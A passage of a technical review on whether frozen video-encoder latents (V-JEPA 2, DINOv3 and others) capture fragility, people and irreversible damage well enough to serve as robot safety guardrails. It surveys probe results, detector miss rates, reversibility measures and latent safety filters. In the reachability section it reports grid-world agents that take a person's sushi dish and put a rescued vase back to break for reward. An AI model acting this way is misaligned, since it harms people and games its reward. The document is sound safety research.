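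If V-JEPA 2 learned physics in general, it might have learned about fragility too. The usual tests show a possible and an impossible version of the same event and train a probe to tell them apart. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) ran such probes on every layer of V-JEPA 2 in three sizes. Accuracy was close to chance in the early layers, rose abruptly to between 85 and 95 percent about a third of the way through the network, and declined again toward the output. The largest version of VideoMAE-v2, which learns by reconstructing pixels, showed a similar rise.

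Joseph and colleagues also found that the encoder, unlike a physics simulator, mostly does not reuse the same physical quantities for different judgments. The directions in the latent that encode which way an object is moving hardly overlap with those that separate possible from impossible events. The researchers conclude that the encoder builds separate features for separate tasks. Good results on one physical judgment are therefore weak evidence about another. The study did not test contact or force, which matter most for breakage.

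The decline toward the output could matter for guardrails because V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor uses the encoder's final latents. A guardrail couldn't use a mid-layer feature that fades before the output. Zhan and colleagues let their probes draw on all layers of V-JEPA 2, so their results may be better than a guardrail could achieve. Punzo and colleagues, however, found little sign of a decline. They tested four depths of the largest V-JEPA 2 encoder with three types of probe on two benchmarks, and the final layer did best in five of the six combinations of probe and benchmark.

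No training method was best overall in their comparison either. The table gives attentive-probe scores, in percent, at each model's best layer. They used the Minimal Video Pairs benchmark to compare linear and attentive probes. On IntPhys2, a probe has to rate both possible versions of a scene above both impossible ones, which would happen one time in six with random ratings.

| Encoder | Training method | Minimal Video Pairs | IntPhys2 |
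|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Latent prediction | 94.4 | 66.0 |
| VideoMAE | Pixel reconstruction | 91.9 | 73.9 |
| LTX-Video | Video generation | 83.0 | 48.4 |

The IntPhys2 test had only 51 scenes, and V-JEPA 2's score varied by about 12 points between runs, so its gap to VideoMAE on that test could be due to chance. Latent prediction does not seem to put an encoder at a disadvantage for this kind of physics.

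But this kind of physics has little to do with breaking. The benchmarks test whether objects keep existing when hidden, move along continuous paths, keep their shape and do not pass through each other. In the videos that Joseph and colleagues used, a cube that turns into a cone counts as impossible. A wine glass that shatters also changes shape, but whether that is possible depends on the material and the impact. A probe could classify all of these videos correctly even if the encoder had not learned which objects break.

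### Can appearance stand in for fragility?

The embeddings can probably distinguish fragile from sturdy for most household objects. Image encoders capture shape well and material to some extent, and the PhysObjects result shows that a frozen encoder's features can support judgments close to people's. People also handle unfamiliar wine glasses safely without testing their strength. V-JEPA 2 has not had the same test, but its encoder distinguishes many everyday actions and objects, so its latents probably separate a typical wine glass from a typical steel pan.

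Appearance can be a poor guide to physical properties, as Zhan and colleagues found when they tested general-purpose AI models on the same videos. GPT-4o compared the viscosity of real liquids with an AUC of 0.99, but scored only 0.63 and 0.59 on the two sets of simulated liquids. The researchers suggest that such models recognize the type of liquid and don't analyze how it flows. Recognizing maple syrup is enough to know that it is thick, but in the simulation a liquid's appearance had nothing to do with its viscosity. V-JEPA 2's probes scored at least 0.94 on the same simulated comparisons because the liquids' movement did indicate their viscosity.

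A fragility probe that works from a still image has the same limitation as GPT-4o, because it can't distinguish objects that look the same. Suppose nine in ten cups with a certain look are glass and the rest are acrylic. The best possible probe would give every one of them, including the acrylic ones, a 90 percent chance of being glass. This mistake does little harm, since the robot is just too careful with a plastic cup. The mistakes are more serious when a fragile object looks sturdy, such as a mug with a hairline crack under the glaze or a thin ceramic bowl with a metallic finish. The probe gives the cracked mug the same score as a sound one, so a guardrail that lets the robot grip sound mugs firmly will let it break the cracked one.

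A developer could have the robot treat every mug as if it were cracked. Kim and colleagues did something similar with the rice bottle, where a cautious threshold kept spills down but also blocked most harmless movements. This approach also works only for objects whose appearance suggests some risk, so the robot would take no extra care with a plain cardboard box, whatever was inside.

Movement could help with some of these cases. Glass is about twice as dense as acrylic, so a glass cup weighs about twice as much as an acrylic copy of the same size. The spring result suggests that V-JEPA 2's latents can reflect weight when an object's movement depends on it. A robot might lift a cup slightly with a compliant gripper and watch how far the gripper sags. The encoder would have to process the clip as a whole, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC encodes each frame separately. Weight is also only a clue to the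 material, and it would not distinguish the cracked mug from an intact one.

A proper test with look-alike pairs would also need measurements of breaking strength. Few measurements exist even for properties that can be measured without breaking the object. *PhysGS* (2025), a method for estimating physical properties from images, was evaluated on a dataset with hardness readings at 31 points on 11 objects and friction readings at six points. In *PhysVGGT*, Paul, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict friction, hardness, stiffness and density from a single image, and relied largely on automatically generated labels because direct measurement is expensive. Measuring fragility would cost more because each measurement of breaking strength destroys the object.

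## Do the embeddings register people?

Human presence is probably the easiest of the three features to find in an embedding. People are visible, unlike fragility, and they appear throughout the internet video used to train V-JEPA 2. Probes on frozen encoders can identify what people are doing and locate their joints. There is much less evidence about partly hidden people, and almost none about people in predicted latents.

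### What frozen encoders contain about people

V-JEPA 2's embeddings hold a lot of information about human movement. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) compares V-JEPA 2 with its successor, V-JEPA 2.1, and with other encoders, all with frozen weights. An attentive probe on V-JEPA 2's embeddings identified the action in 87.3 percent of clips on Kinetics-400 and 90.2 percent on Diving-48, a benchmark of competitive dives.

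The embeddings also contain some information about what a person will do next. In the Epic-Kitchens test, the probe receives a clip from a head-mounted camera that ends one second before an action begins, and picks five of 3,568 possible actions. Averaged over the kinds of action, the five picks included the right one 39.7 percent of the time for V-JEPA 2 and 40.8 percent for V-JEPA 2.1. The best earlier system, with eight billion parameters, scored 27.6 percent.

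Segmentation tests whether the latents show where things are. A linear layer assigns a category, such as "person" or "car", to each part of a picture. The score, mIoU, is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover, averaged over all categories.

| Frozen encoder | Kinetics-400 actions, accuracy | Pascal VOC photographs, mIoU | Cityscapes street scenes, mIoU |
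|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 (1 billion parameters) | 87.3 | 63.9 | 45.9 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 (2 billion) | 87.7 | 85.0 | 73.5 |
| DINOv3 (7 billion) | 87.8 | 86.6 | 81.1 |

The three encoders are equally good at recognizing actions, but V-JEPA 2 is far behind in segmentation. A stronger readout can extract more from DINOv3. *DINOv3* reports that a 100-million-parameter detector on top of the frozen encoder scored 65.6 mean average precision on COCO, a standard object-detection benchmark, and 66.4 on a version of COCO with deliberately unusual images.

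*Human-JEPA* (Wei, Sun and Zhao, 2026) trained the same kind of probe on several frozen encoders to locate people's joints in photographs. The 300-million-parameter versions of V-JEPA 2.1 and DINOv3 scored average precisions of 0.614 and 0.564. Sapiens2, a larger encoder trained on images of people, scored 0.591. Training V-JEPA 2.1 further on videos and pictures of people, which produced the Human-JEPA encoder, raised its score only to 0.620, so the encoder had already learned nearly all of this ability from general video.

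Further training can also destroy this information. When Wei and colleagues simply continued V-JEPA 2.1's training on more video, the joint score fell from 0.614 to 0.110 even as the training loss kept improving. Accuracy on human actions dropped by only four points, so an action benchmark would not have clearly shown the damage either.

None of these scores measures how well a probe separates a scene with a person from an empty one. Nearly every clip in an action benchmark contains a person, and the segmentation and detection scores average the results for people with those for objects such as cars and chairs. *How do Foundation Models Compare to Skeleton-Based Approaches for Gesture Recognition* (2025) first ran a separate person detector, then used frozen V-JEPA only to recognize the gestures people made to a robot.

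### A person who covers 2 of 256 patches

A person at the far end of a room might cover only two of the 256 patches in V-JEPA 2-AC's frame. A guardrail that uses only the average of the patch vectors can lose nearly all information about a person this small, as it can with any small object.

Take the direction in the latent that best indicates a person. Suppose that each patch's value along this direction varies randomly with standard deviation σ, independently of the other patches, and that a person raises the value by d in the two patches they cover. Then

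$$\text{shift in the average} = \frac{2d}{256} = \frac{d}{128}, \qquad \text{spread of the average} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{256}} = \frac{\sigma}{16}, \qquad \frac{d/128}{\sigma/16} = \frac{1}{8}\cdot\frac{d}{\sigma}$$

Averaging reduces the noise, but it reduces the person's signal more, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls by a factor of eight. Suppose d is 4σ and the noise is normally distributed. A guardrail that checks every patch and raises an alarm when any value exceeds 3.5σ detects the person in about 90 percent of frames, with false alarms in about 6 percent of empty ones. A guardrail that uses the average, with the same false-alarm rate, detects the person in about 14 percent of frames.

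Real patches are not independent. A change in lighting shifts all of them together, and averaging does not cancel that shift, so the average could do even worse. But the encoder also mixes information between patches, so a person may alter the vectors of patches they do not cover, which would help the average.

The closest measurement comes from medicine. In *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026) altered tiny regions of chest X-rays and trained linear probes to distinguish the altered images from clean ones. They used five frozen transformers, including DINOv2 and DINOv3 but no JEPA. Probes on the single vector that summarizes each image had an AUC between 0.500 and 0.524, essentially chance. Probes on the average of the patch vectors did no better for the smallest changes but improved for some larger ones.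 Probes on only the patches at the altered spot had an AUC close to 1.

These alterations were smaller than a two-patch person, so the average should do somewhat better with people. The researchers also gave the local probe the location of the change, whereas a guardrail has to search all 256 patches, and each one is another chance for a false alarm.

V-JEPA 2-AC predicts a full grid of patch vectors, and so does DINO-WM, a planner built on a frozen DINOv2 encoder, according to *stable-worldmodel* (2026). LeWorldModel produces only one vector per frame, so a guardrail in that model has no patch vectors to check.

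Even with a full grid, V-JEPA 2's patch vectors may describe their own patches poorly. Its training loss applies only at hidden positions. Mur-Labadia and colleagues argue that this does not train the encoder to store local detail in the vectors of visible patches, so it can use them to collect information about the whole scene. When they applied the loss to visible patches too, a 300-million-parameter model's linear segmentation score on another benchmark, ADE20K, rose from 22.2 to 33.8. Its accuracy on hand movements fell from 72.8 to 62.5 percent, but also applying the losses at intermediate layers recovered most of the drop.

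The older encoder, which V-JEPA 2-AC uses, gets strong results with attentive probes. This suggests that much of the information is present but spread out, so a guardrail to protect people would probably need an attentive probe too. Hands may be easier to locate in the newer encoder, V-JEPA 2.1. *V-JEPA Hand* (2026) shows hands and forearms as coherent regions in that encoder's features, but only after it was trained to track hands.

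Resolution also matters. The DINOv3 detector worked on images of up to 2,048 pixels. A person who covers two patches in V-JEPA 2-AC's 256-pixel frame would cover 128 in a 2,048-pixel version of the same image.

### How often do detectors overlook people?

The most relevant metric for safety is the miss rate, the share of people the system fails to detect, at the single confidence threshold where the guardrail has to run. Average precision combines results over many thresholds. Published miss rates come mostly from pedestrian detectors trained end to end, so they show which people are hard to detect but don't measure how well frozen embeddings register them.

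*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in European cities. The table gives the miss rates of four of the detectors, in percent. At a threshold of 0, every detection counts, however doubtful.

| Detector | Threshold 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 1.2 | 5.6 | 8.1 | 10.8 |
| ALFNet | 7.2 | 34.1 | 43.9 | 60.6 |
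| CSP | 12.6 | 25.1 | 35.8 | 52.2 |
| MGAN | 15.1 | 41.9 | 44.4 | 47.0 |

The scoring behind these figures is somewhat too strict for this purpose, since a detection counted only if its box closely overlapped the true one, and a robot may not need an exact box to stop. The figures also exclude anyone less than about 60 pixels tall. For comparison, two stacked patches in V-JEPA 2-AC's frame are 32 pixels tall.

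Partly hidden people are much harder to detect. In *Occlusion for Free* (2026), a detector missed 3 percent of fully visible pedestrians and 27 percent of largely hidden ones. The hidden pedestrians were also farther away on average, which may explain part of the gap. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that hiding someone's lower body hurts detection more than hiding the head or upper body. A diner's legs are usually under the table, so a detector trained on pedestrians could have trouble with the people our table-clearing robot works around.

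A hand at the edge of the frame is harder still, because the rest of the body is out of view. In examples from *DensePed-Lite* (2026), a standard detector responded weakly or not at all to pedestrians cut off by the image boundary. The paper's improved detector found them, so at least some of these failures come from the detector rather than from missing information in the image.

People who stand still may also be harder to detect. The detectors in Khoshkdahan and colleagues' study missed people with their legs together, who are usually standing, more often than people in a walking pose. They also more often missed people seen from the side, as someone crossing the road typically is. All the detectors worked on single images, so the difference must come from the person's shape. V-JEPA 2-AC's encoder also receives one frame at a time, so it can't use movement to find someone.

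No one appears to have published miss rates for people lying down with any of these frozen encoders. Someone who has collapsed on the floor is harder to detect because the pose is rare in most video, the person is still, and furniture may hide part of the body. Human-JEPA's extra training may not help, because its developers chose video clips largely because they showed full bodies.

Miss rates also differ between groups of people. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite earlier work in which detectors missed children 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults, and other work in which precision was lower for people with darker skin in poor light. DINOv3 scores well on COCO images in unusual styles, which is encouraging, but that benchmark does not compare groups of people, so a developer would have to measure the miss rate for each group.

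### Where the person will be next

A guardrail needs to estimate whether the arm and the person will collide, which depends on where both are going. If it reacted to presence alone, it would stop the robot whenever anyone sat at the table.

The Ego4D benchmark nearly tests the person's half of this. A model is given half a second of head-camera video and a sharp final image. It has to mark the object the wearer will touch next, name the object and the action, and predict the moment of contact to within a quarter of a second. Mur-Labadia and colleagues trained the same kind of detector on several frozen encoders. The table gives average precision out of 100.

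| Frozen encoder | Object's location | Location and time of contact | Location, time, object and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 45.7 | 16.7 | 6.3 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 50.7 | 20.2 | 8.2 |
| DINOv3 | 50.2 | 14.2 | 5.8 |

DINOv3 locates the object about as well as V-JEPA 2.1 but is worse at predicting when the hand will arrive, so training on video seems to help with timing. Every encoder scores much lower when timing counts. The scores also measure predictions about the camera wearer's own hands, whereas a robot watches other people from outside.

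Risk also depends on distance. With a linear probe on indoor photographs, the typical depth error was 0.64 meters for V-JEPA 2 and 0.31 meters for V-JEPA 2.1. Both errors are too large to predict whether a gripper will pass in front of a hand or hit it. A stronger probe or a second camera might reduce the error.

### Does a person survive the planner's predictions?

A guardrail scores predicted latents, but no one appears to have tested whether a person who is detectable in the current frame's embedding stays detectable in V-JEPA 2-AC's predictions. A few studies have examined related questions.

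Wei and colleagues gave Human-JEPA the first half of each of 20 video clips and compared its predicted latents for the second half with the real ones. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match in direction, was 0.873. Repeating the last observed latent scored 0.798, so the predictor had learned something about how the scenes would develop. But the comparison covers whole latents, so the prediction could omit a small person without changing the score much.

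V-JEPA 2.1's own predictor did worse in a related test. A probe given only the encoder's latents for the first half of a clip identified the action 78.9 percent of the time. Adding the predicted latents lowered accuracy to 75.9 percent.

They also tested whether predictors use one person's behavior to forecast another's. In clips of two people, they hid one person and measured how much the prediction error rose when they also removed the other from the input. Across nine training designs, the error on everyday video rose by at most 0.72 percent. A robot with a similar predictor may fail to predict that someone will pull back a hand as its arm approaches, or reach out to take a plate from it.

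Models that forecast DINO features keep track of moving objects over short periods. The model in *Back to the Features* (2025) predicts the features of video frames 0.2 and 0.5 seconds ahead more accurately than V-JEPA, and well enough for a segmentation layer to work on them. *Latent-Foresight* (2026) shows two street scenes in which its forecasts place moving objects better than those of two earlier models. None of these tests involved robot actions.

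Predicted features may represent an object's size less accurately during contact. *Four Logged Interactions for Control of New Shapes* (2026) ran DINO-WM's predictor for five steps on 350 block-pushing problems, turned the predicted features back into images and measured the block's area. Blocks with unfamiliar shapes kept 94 to 98 percent of their true area when the pusher was not touching them. During contact, they kept 76 percent at the first step and 64 percent by the fifth, while familiar blocks kept 84 to 87 percent. The network that produced the images may have caused some of the shrinkage.

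Predictions for a hand may differ from those for a block, but V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor was trained on recordings of a robot arm handling objects, where contact with people was presumably rare. If a hand faded from its predictions as the block did, the guardrail would miss the hand in exactly the plans where the arm hits it.

This would be fairly simple to test. A researcher could take recordings of an arm working near people, run the predictor on the arm's real movements, and apply the same hand probe to the predicted latents and to the latents of the frames that followed. The researcher should break down the miss rates by why the person is hard to see. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) is a starting point because it has separate categories for pedestrians hidden by objects and by other people. However, it counts people cut off by the frame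 as hidden by objects. A robot's test would need a separate category for them to show how often the probe misses a hand reaching in from the side.

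## Do the embeddings register damage, and whether it can be undone?

Suppose the robot's camera shows a plate with a chipped rim. The image can show only the damage, but a guardrail against irreversible damage also has to determine whether the robot's plan caused it and whether it can be undone.

A cost computed from one latent has the form G(E(s<sub>T</sub>)), where s<sub>T</sub> is the final situation and E is the encoder. It doesn't depend on the starting situation s<sub>0</sub>, so it is the same whether the robot chipped the plate or found it chipped. Reversibility also depends on s<sub>0</sub>, because a plate that was already chipped leaves the robot nothing to undo, while no sequence of actions can return a plate it chipped to its intact state.

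The cost needs some record of the past. The latent could carry one, as Dreamer's does, or the cost could take a stored latent from the start of the task as a second input. Storing only the previous frame would not be enough, because the planner replans after every action. One step after a break, the stored frame would already show the shards.

A single latent can be enough if the designer chooses the reference in advance, for example by asking whether a cube can still be put back on the table. Most of the reversibility experiments below work this way.

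Even a before-and-after comparison does not establish what caused the damage, because a guest may have chipped the plate while the robot was working. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore scores an action a by its outcome minus β · HR(X<sub>t</sub>; a, a′), where HR is the rate of harm in situation X<sub>t</sub> relative to a reference action a′. If the reference action is to stand still, the robot has to predict what would happen to the plate if it took action a and if it stood still.

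### Does it look broken?

The best evidence on visible damage comes from industrial inspection, mostly with DINO encoders. Most inspection methods receive examples of intact objects. PatchCore, as *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) describes it, stores the patch vectors of defect-free examples and scores each new patch by its distance to that memory. In its simplest form, the score of patch i is

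$$a_i = \min_{m \in M} \lVert z_i - m \rVert$$

where z<sub>i</sub> is the patch's vector and M is the memory. A scratch gets a high score because its vector resembles nothing in the memory. Nobody has to label any defects, but somebody has to supply the intact examples.

Results are good but uneven. *MATCH* (2026) reports that RD4AD, another detector that learns from intact examples, had an AUROC of 0.866 on images from the Real-IAD collection with a small DINOv3 encoder. In that paper's own detector, an older convolutional network worked about as well as DINOv3. Defects in battery electrodes are harder to detect. In *LIBAD* (2026), four detectors used DINOv3 features from visible-light and X-ray images. With thresholds set to catch 95 percent of defects, they raised false alarms on 59.5 to 68.1 percent of normal cases.

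Zero-shot detectors receive no intact examples of the type of object they inspect. *AD-DINOv3* (2025) had a pixel-level AUROC of 0.916 on MVTec AD, a standard set of industrial photographs, but an F1 score of only 0.501. Defects cover few pixels, so false alarms are a problem here, as they are with rare hazards. Deciding whether an image contains a defect seems easier. *Crane* (2025), which uses DINOv2 to guide its attention, had an average image-level AUROC of 0.925 on seven industrial datasets.

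These detectors flag anything unusual, which is not the same as damage. *Flownomaly* (2026), which learns from a few examples using DINOv2 features, missed a cable's swapped wires because each piece of wire looked normal. A detector trained only on images of a neatly set table could also flag an unfamiliar but intact bowl.

*Embedding Predictive Adaptation and Refinement for Multi-Modal Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses masked latent prediction to adapt frozen encoders to factory images, then compares each patch with its nearest normal prototype. *MADJEPA* (2026) trains an I-JEPA as the first stage of a detector for medical images. The paper lists it as an advantage that I-JEPA's latents are less sensitive to pixel-level variations, but this could be a drawback for a guardrail, because a hairline crack is only a few pixels wide. No one appears to have published a test of whether V-JEPA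 2's frozen latents separate broken household objects from intact ones.

### Does the video show a change?

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations* (Tjitrahardja, 2026) is the one direct test of V-JEPA 2 on changes in objects. It used 5,000 eight-second clips from head-mounted cameras. In half of them, an object changed physically, for example in shape or texture. The study trained linear probes on the output of the frozen 300-million-parameter V-JEPA 2 encoder to tell which clips contained a change. The probes learned from clips with and without changes, but had no separate picture of the intact object.

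| What the probe received | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole clip | 0.575 | 0.623 |
| 8 time steps | 0.613 | 0.665 |
| 32 time steps | 0.654 | 0.702 |
| 32 time steps, sparse features | 0.682 | 0.751 |

A second network produces the sparse features by rewriting each patch vector as a combination of at most 32 of 16,384 learned features. Scores rose as the probe received more time steps, which makes sense because detecting a change means comparing different moments.

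Even the best score is far below V-JEPA 2's results on action recognition. Some of the gap may come from the probes, which were linear and pooled all the patches at each time step. In Punzo and colleagues' tests, linear probes badly understated how well V-JEPA 2 represents physics. Tjitrahardja used only one split of the data, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise.

It is also unclear what the probes detected. Tjitrahardja inspected the ten sparse features whose activity rose most around the moment of change. Five showed a recurring pattern, and all five patterns involved handling, such as a hand approaching an object or pressing on it. The correlation between when a feature peaked and when the change occurred was at most 0.15. A guardrail built on such features might respond to a hand gripping a glass but provide little information about whether the glass broke.

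In the benchmark, the "point of no return" is only the frame in which the change begins. A change in shape can be reversible or permanent, and the probing task did not require distinguishing the two.

### Learning reversibility from the order of events

A film of a breaking glass looks wrong when played backward, but a film of someone sliding a plate across a table looks fine. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) used this difference to estimate reversibility without labels. They defined the degree of reversibility of an action in state s as the highest probability of returning to s, over all the ways the agent could behave afterward. This is hard to compute, so they trained a classifier to predict which of two observations from the same recording came first.

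Let φ̄<sub>π</sub>(s, a) be the classifier's probability that s comes after the state that a produces, averaged over the possible results of a. The label π stands for the behavior in the recordings. Grinsztajn and colleagues proved that

$$\bar\phi_\pi(s,a) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\phi_\pi(s,a)$$

where φ<sub>π</sub> is the true probability of getting back to s under that behavior. If intact glasses never follow broken ones, φ̄<sub>π</sub> is close to zero, and the true probability must be too. In their experiments, agents in simple games used this signal to stay off grass that their steps would spoil, and to solve box-pushing puzzles with fewer dead ends.

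A low bound shows that the recordings contain almost no returns to the earlier state, but the bound can be high even for irreversible damage if the encoder drops that damage. When a cracked mug and an intact one share a latent, the classifier can only guess which came first, so φ̄<sub>π</sub> is one half, which is also a possible value for a fully reversible action.

The estimate also depends on what people did in the recordings. If guests unfold their napkins and never refold them, unfolding a napkin looks as irreversible as breaking a glass.

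Later work found other problems. *Learning to Undo* (2025) objects that the classifier compares only observations within a fixed time window, so it misses longer ways back, and that it applies one threshold to every situation. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, point out that once an object has come to rest on the floor, successive frames are identical. Their order carries no information, so the classifier can't distinguish an object permanently out of reach from one that is just lying still. It could still flag the fall itself if it compared a frame from before the fall with one from after.

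### Which states can still be reached?

A more direct approach is to calculate what an action puts out of reach. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, defined the reachability of state y from state x as

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where N<sub>π</sub>(x; y) is the number of steps from x to y under policy π and γ is at most 1. With γ = 1, R is the probability of ever getting there. If x is the current state and b a baseline state to compare it with, an obvious penalty is 1 − R(x; b), the unreachability of the baseline. But this penalty is already at its maximum after one broken vase, so breaking a hundred more costs nothing. Relative reachability instead counts everything that the agent has put out of reach:

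$$D(x, b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{y} \max\big(0,\; R(b;y) - R(x;y)\big)$$

The sum runs over all n possible states y. Suppose a state is a list of which glasses are broken, and γ = 1. From a table of intact glasses, the robot can reach every combination. After it breaks one glass, half of the combinations are out of reach, and the penalty is 0.5. After two it is 0.75, and after three 0.875, so each further glass adds less to the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value them.

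The choice of baseline matters as much as the formula. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is also penalized for irreversible changes that other people make. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' grid worlds, agents with this baseline took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt before a hungry person could eat it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent can have an incentive to undo its own good work. One agent rescued a vase from a belt, collected the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step avoided both problems, provided that the comparison included delayed effects.

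Applying this measure to latents instead of grid-world states would require four things. The latent has to differ between the intact state and the broken one, because otherwise R between them is 1 and the penalty is zero. The system needs an estimate of which latents can follow from which, and a predictor that wrongly predicts that shards can turn back into a glass would make the damage look reversible. The system also needs a prediction of what happens if the robot does nothing. Finally, it needs a manageable set of states to average over, since Krakovna and colleagues write that the exact sum is intractable beyond grid worlds.

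### A learned way back on JEPA latents

*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring reachability on JEPA latents. Its planner uses a frozen LeWorldModel, trained separately for each task, and a learned function d(z, z′) that estimates how many short bursts of action it takes to get from one latent to another. Training raises d for random pairs of frames but holds it to about 1 for consecutive ones. It also makes d obey the triangle inequality, so a route through a third state is never shorter than the direct estimate.

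Suppose an agent falls through ice. The fall takes one step, so d from the ice to the water is at most about 1. No recording shows an agent climbing out, so training can push d from the water back to the ice up to its cap of 50. The function thus learns, without any failure labels, that the fall is irreversible.

This only works if d is allowed to be asymmetric. Let u be the latent just before the fall, v the latent after it and g the latent of the goal. The triangle inequality gives

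$$d(v, g) \le d(v, u) + d(u, g)$$

If d is symmetric, the distance out, d(v, u), equals the distance in, which is at most about 1. Falling through the ice then adds at most about one step to the estimated journey, even though the agent will never arrive. On four simulated navigation and reaching tasks, with the same eight sampled futures for each plan, planning with the asymmetric cost succeeded in 88.9 percent of trials, compared with 61.1 percent for the symmetric cost and 61.9 percent for LeWorldModel's ordinary latent distance.

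The sampled futures mattered too. With the asymmetric cost but only one predicted future, success was 67.9 percent. LeWorldModel minimizes squared error, so when an agent might either cross the ice or fall, it predicts roughly the average of the two, which matches neither. V-JEPA 2-AC minimizes absolute error, which favors the median. If an accident has less than an even chance, the median outcome is no accident, so the prediction could leave the accident out.

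The tasks made damage easy to see, because the dangerous region was visible in every frame and whatever fell or broke turned dark. Failures were also common in the training data, where the arm broke in 15.5 percent of episodes in one reaching task and 21.6 percent in the other. In a further task, where a robot arm could drop a cube into a hole, the planner succeeded in 0.5 percent of trials. Chowdhury and colleagues explain that the arm fills most of the image and the embedding barely changes when the cube moves. A better cost could not make up for how little the embedding registers the cube.

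Their planner also measures only the time to the goal. It penalizes a fall because falling blocks the goal, but shattering a glass beside the robot's route adds no penalty because the glass isn't in the way. A guardrail could use the same function to compute d(ẑ, z<sub>0</sub>), the estimated time to return from a predicted latent to the starting one. γ raised to that power approximates Krakovna and colleagues' R. Chowdhury and colleagues did not test this use.

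Testing a guardrail like this would require knowing whether each change can actually be undone. Shaik and Venkataraman determined this in simulation by saving the complete state, searching for a way back and then restoring the saved state. Their benchmark covers objects pushed off tables, scattered grains, torn cloth and burnt-out motors, but they leave realistic fracture to future work. They call their labels a lower bound on irreversibility, but the labels may overstate it, because a failed search does not prove that no way back exists.

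They also tested whether a camera image is enough to tell if a state is recoverable. Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model, had an AUROC of 0.52 when asked directly, but a linear probe on its frozen visual features scored above 0.95. The probes did not transfer to different families of tasks, because a cube on the floor and a torn cloth look nothing alike. This suggests that the probes learned what failure looks like in each task, not reversibility in general. No one has used the benchmark on a latent-prediction encoder.

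### Damage that leaves no visible trace

A shattered glass is easy to detect because the shards stay in view, but other damage can be harder to see. An overheated battery may look normal again once it cools, and a cutting board that has touched raw chicken looks clean after a wipe. If a software agent deletes a file, one of Krakovna and colleagues' examples of a side effect, the screen may show only a slightly shorter list. Whether the deletion can be undone depends on whether there is a backup, which the screen doesn't show.

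An encoder that receives only the final image can't detect damage the image doesn't show, as with the rice hidden in the opaque bottle. Other sensors can help. *GURU* (2026) describes a JEPA trained on a reactor's operating data instead of pictures. A detector compared the JEPA's frozen latents with a reference set of normal ones, and the detector's score rose during each simulated disturbance and fell back between them. This is useful for monitoring a reactor, but a guardrail against lasting damage would have to keep a record of the alarm after the score falls.

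Memory of earlier events can sometimes replace the sensor. The camera may have recorded the chicken touching the board or the pointer clicking "delete", even if the final frame shows no sign of it. A latent that retained information about those events could still mark the board as contaminated. V-JEPA 2-AC's single-frame latents can't do this, and no one appears to have tested whether V-JEPA 2's clip latents retain such an event after its visible traces are gone. V-JEPA 2's standard clips are also short. The encoder received eight seconds at a time in Tjitrahardja's test, but a board can stay contaminated for hours.

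## How can a latent cost read zero while harm occurs?

If a clean cutting board and a contaminated one have the same latent, a safety cost computed from that latent gives them the same score. When that score is zero, the planner incurs no penalty for spreading the contamination. The cost can also be wrongly zero when the encoder keeps the feature that distinguishes the boards, because the predictor may lose it or the cost may not use it.

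### One latent, two situations

The fiber of a latent is the set of all physical situations that the encoder maps to it. Let g(x) be the camera image of situation x, E the encoder, and C any cost computed from the latent and an action a. If x and x′ lie on the same fiber, then E(g(x)) = E(g(x′)), and so

$$C\big(E(g(x)),\, a\big) = C\big(E(g(x')),\, a\big)$$

because C receives the same two inputs. Suppose the action is harmless in x and breaks a glass in x′. A cost that rates it safe is wrong about x′, and a cost that rates it harmful is wrong about x. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, prove this for safety filters. They call a fiber contaminated for an action if the action is safe in one of its situations and unsafe in another. With an undetected glass to the left of a cup, the fiber is contaminated for a push to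 the left, but perhaps not for lifting the cup straight up.

The argument covers whole plans too. The predictor computes its first future latent from the present one and the first action, and each later latent from the one before. Both situations therefore produce the same sequence of predicted latents, and a guardrail summed over that sequence gives the same total. (V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor also receives the arm's pose, so the two situations have to share that as well.)

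A second encoder helps only if the two situations produce different camera images. It could then distinguish situations to which the first encoder gave the same embedding, such as a table with a small glass on it and the same table without the glass. No encoder can detect a crack hidden under a mug's glaze, because the crack doesn't appear in the image.

An encoder can maximize its training objective and still have contaminated fibers. *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (2021) gives an example with four states and two actions. Two of the states need opposite actions to reach the reward, but under random actions both lead to the same distribution of next states. An encoder can merge them and still achieve the highest possible mutual information between present and future latents, which is the quantity that next-step prediction maximizes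 in Levy and colleagues' theory. The best policy on the merged latent gets half the reward. Like V-JEPA 2's training, the objective doesn't use actions, so keeping the two states apart doesn't increase the mutual information.

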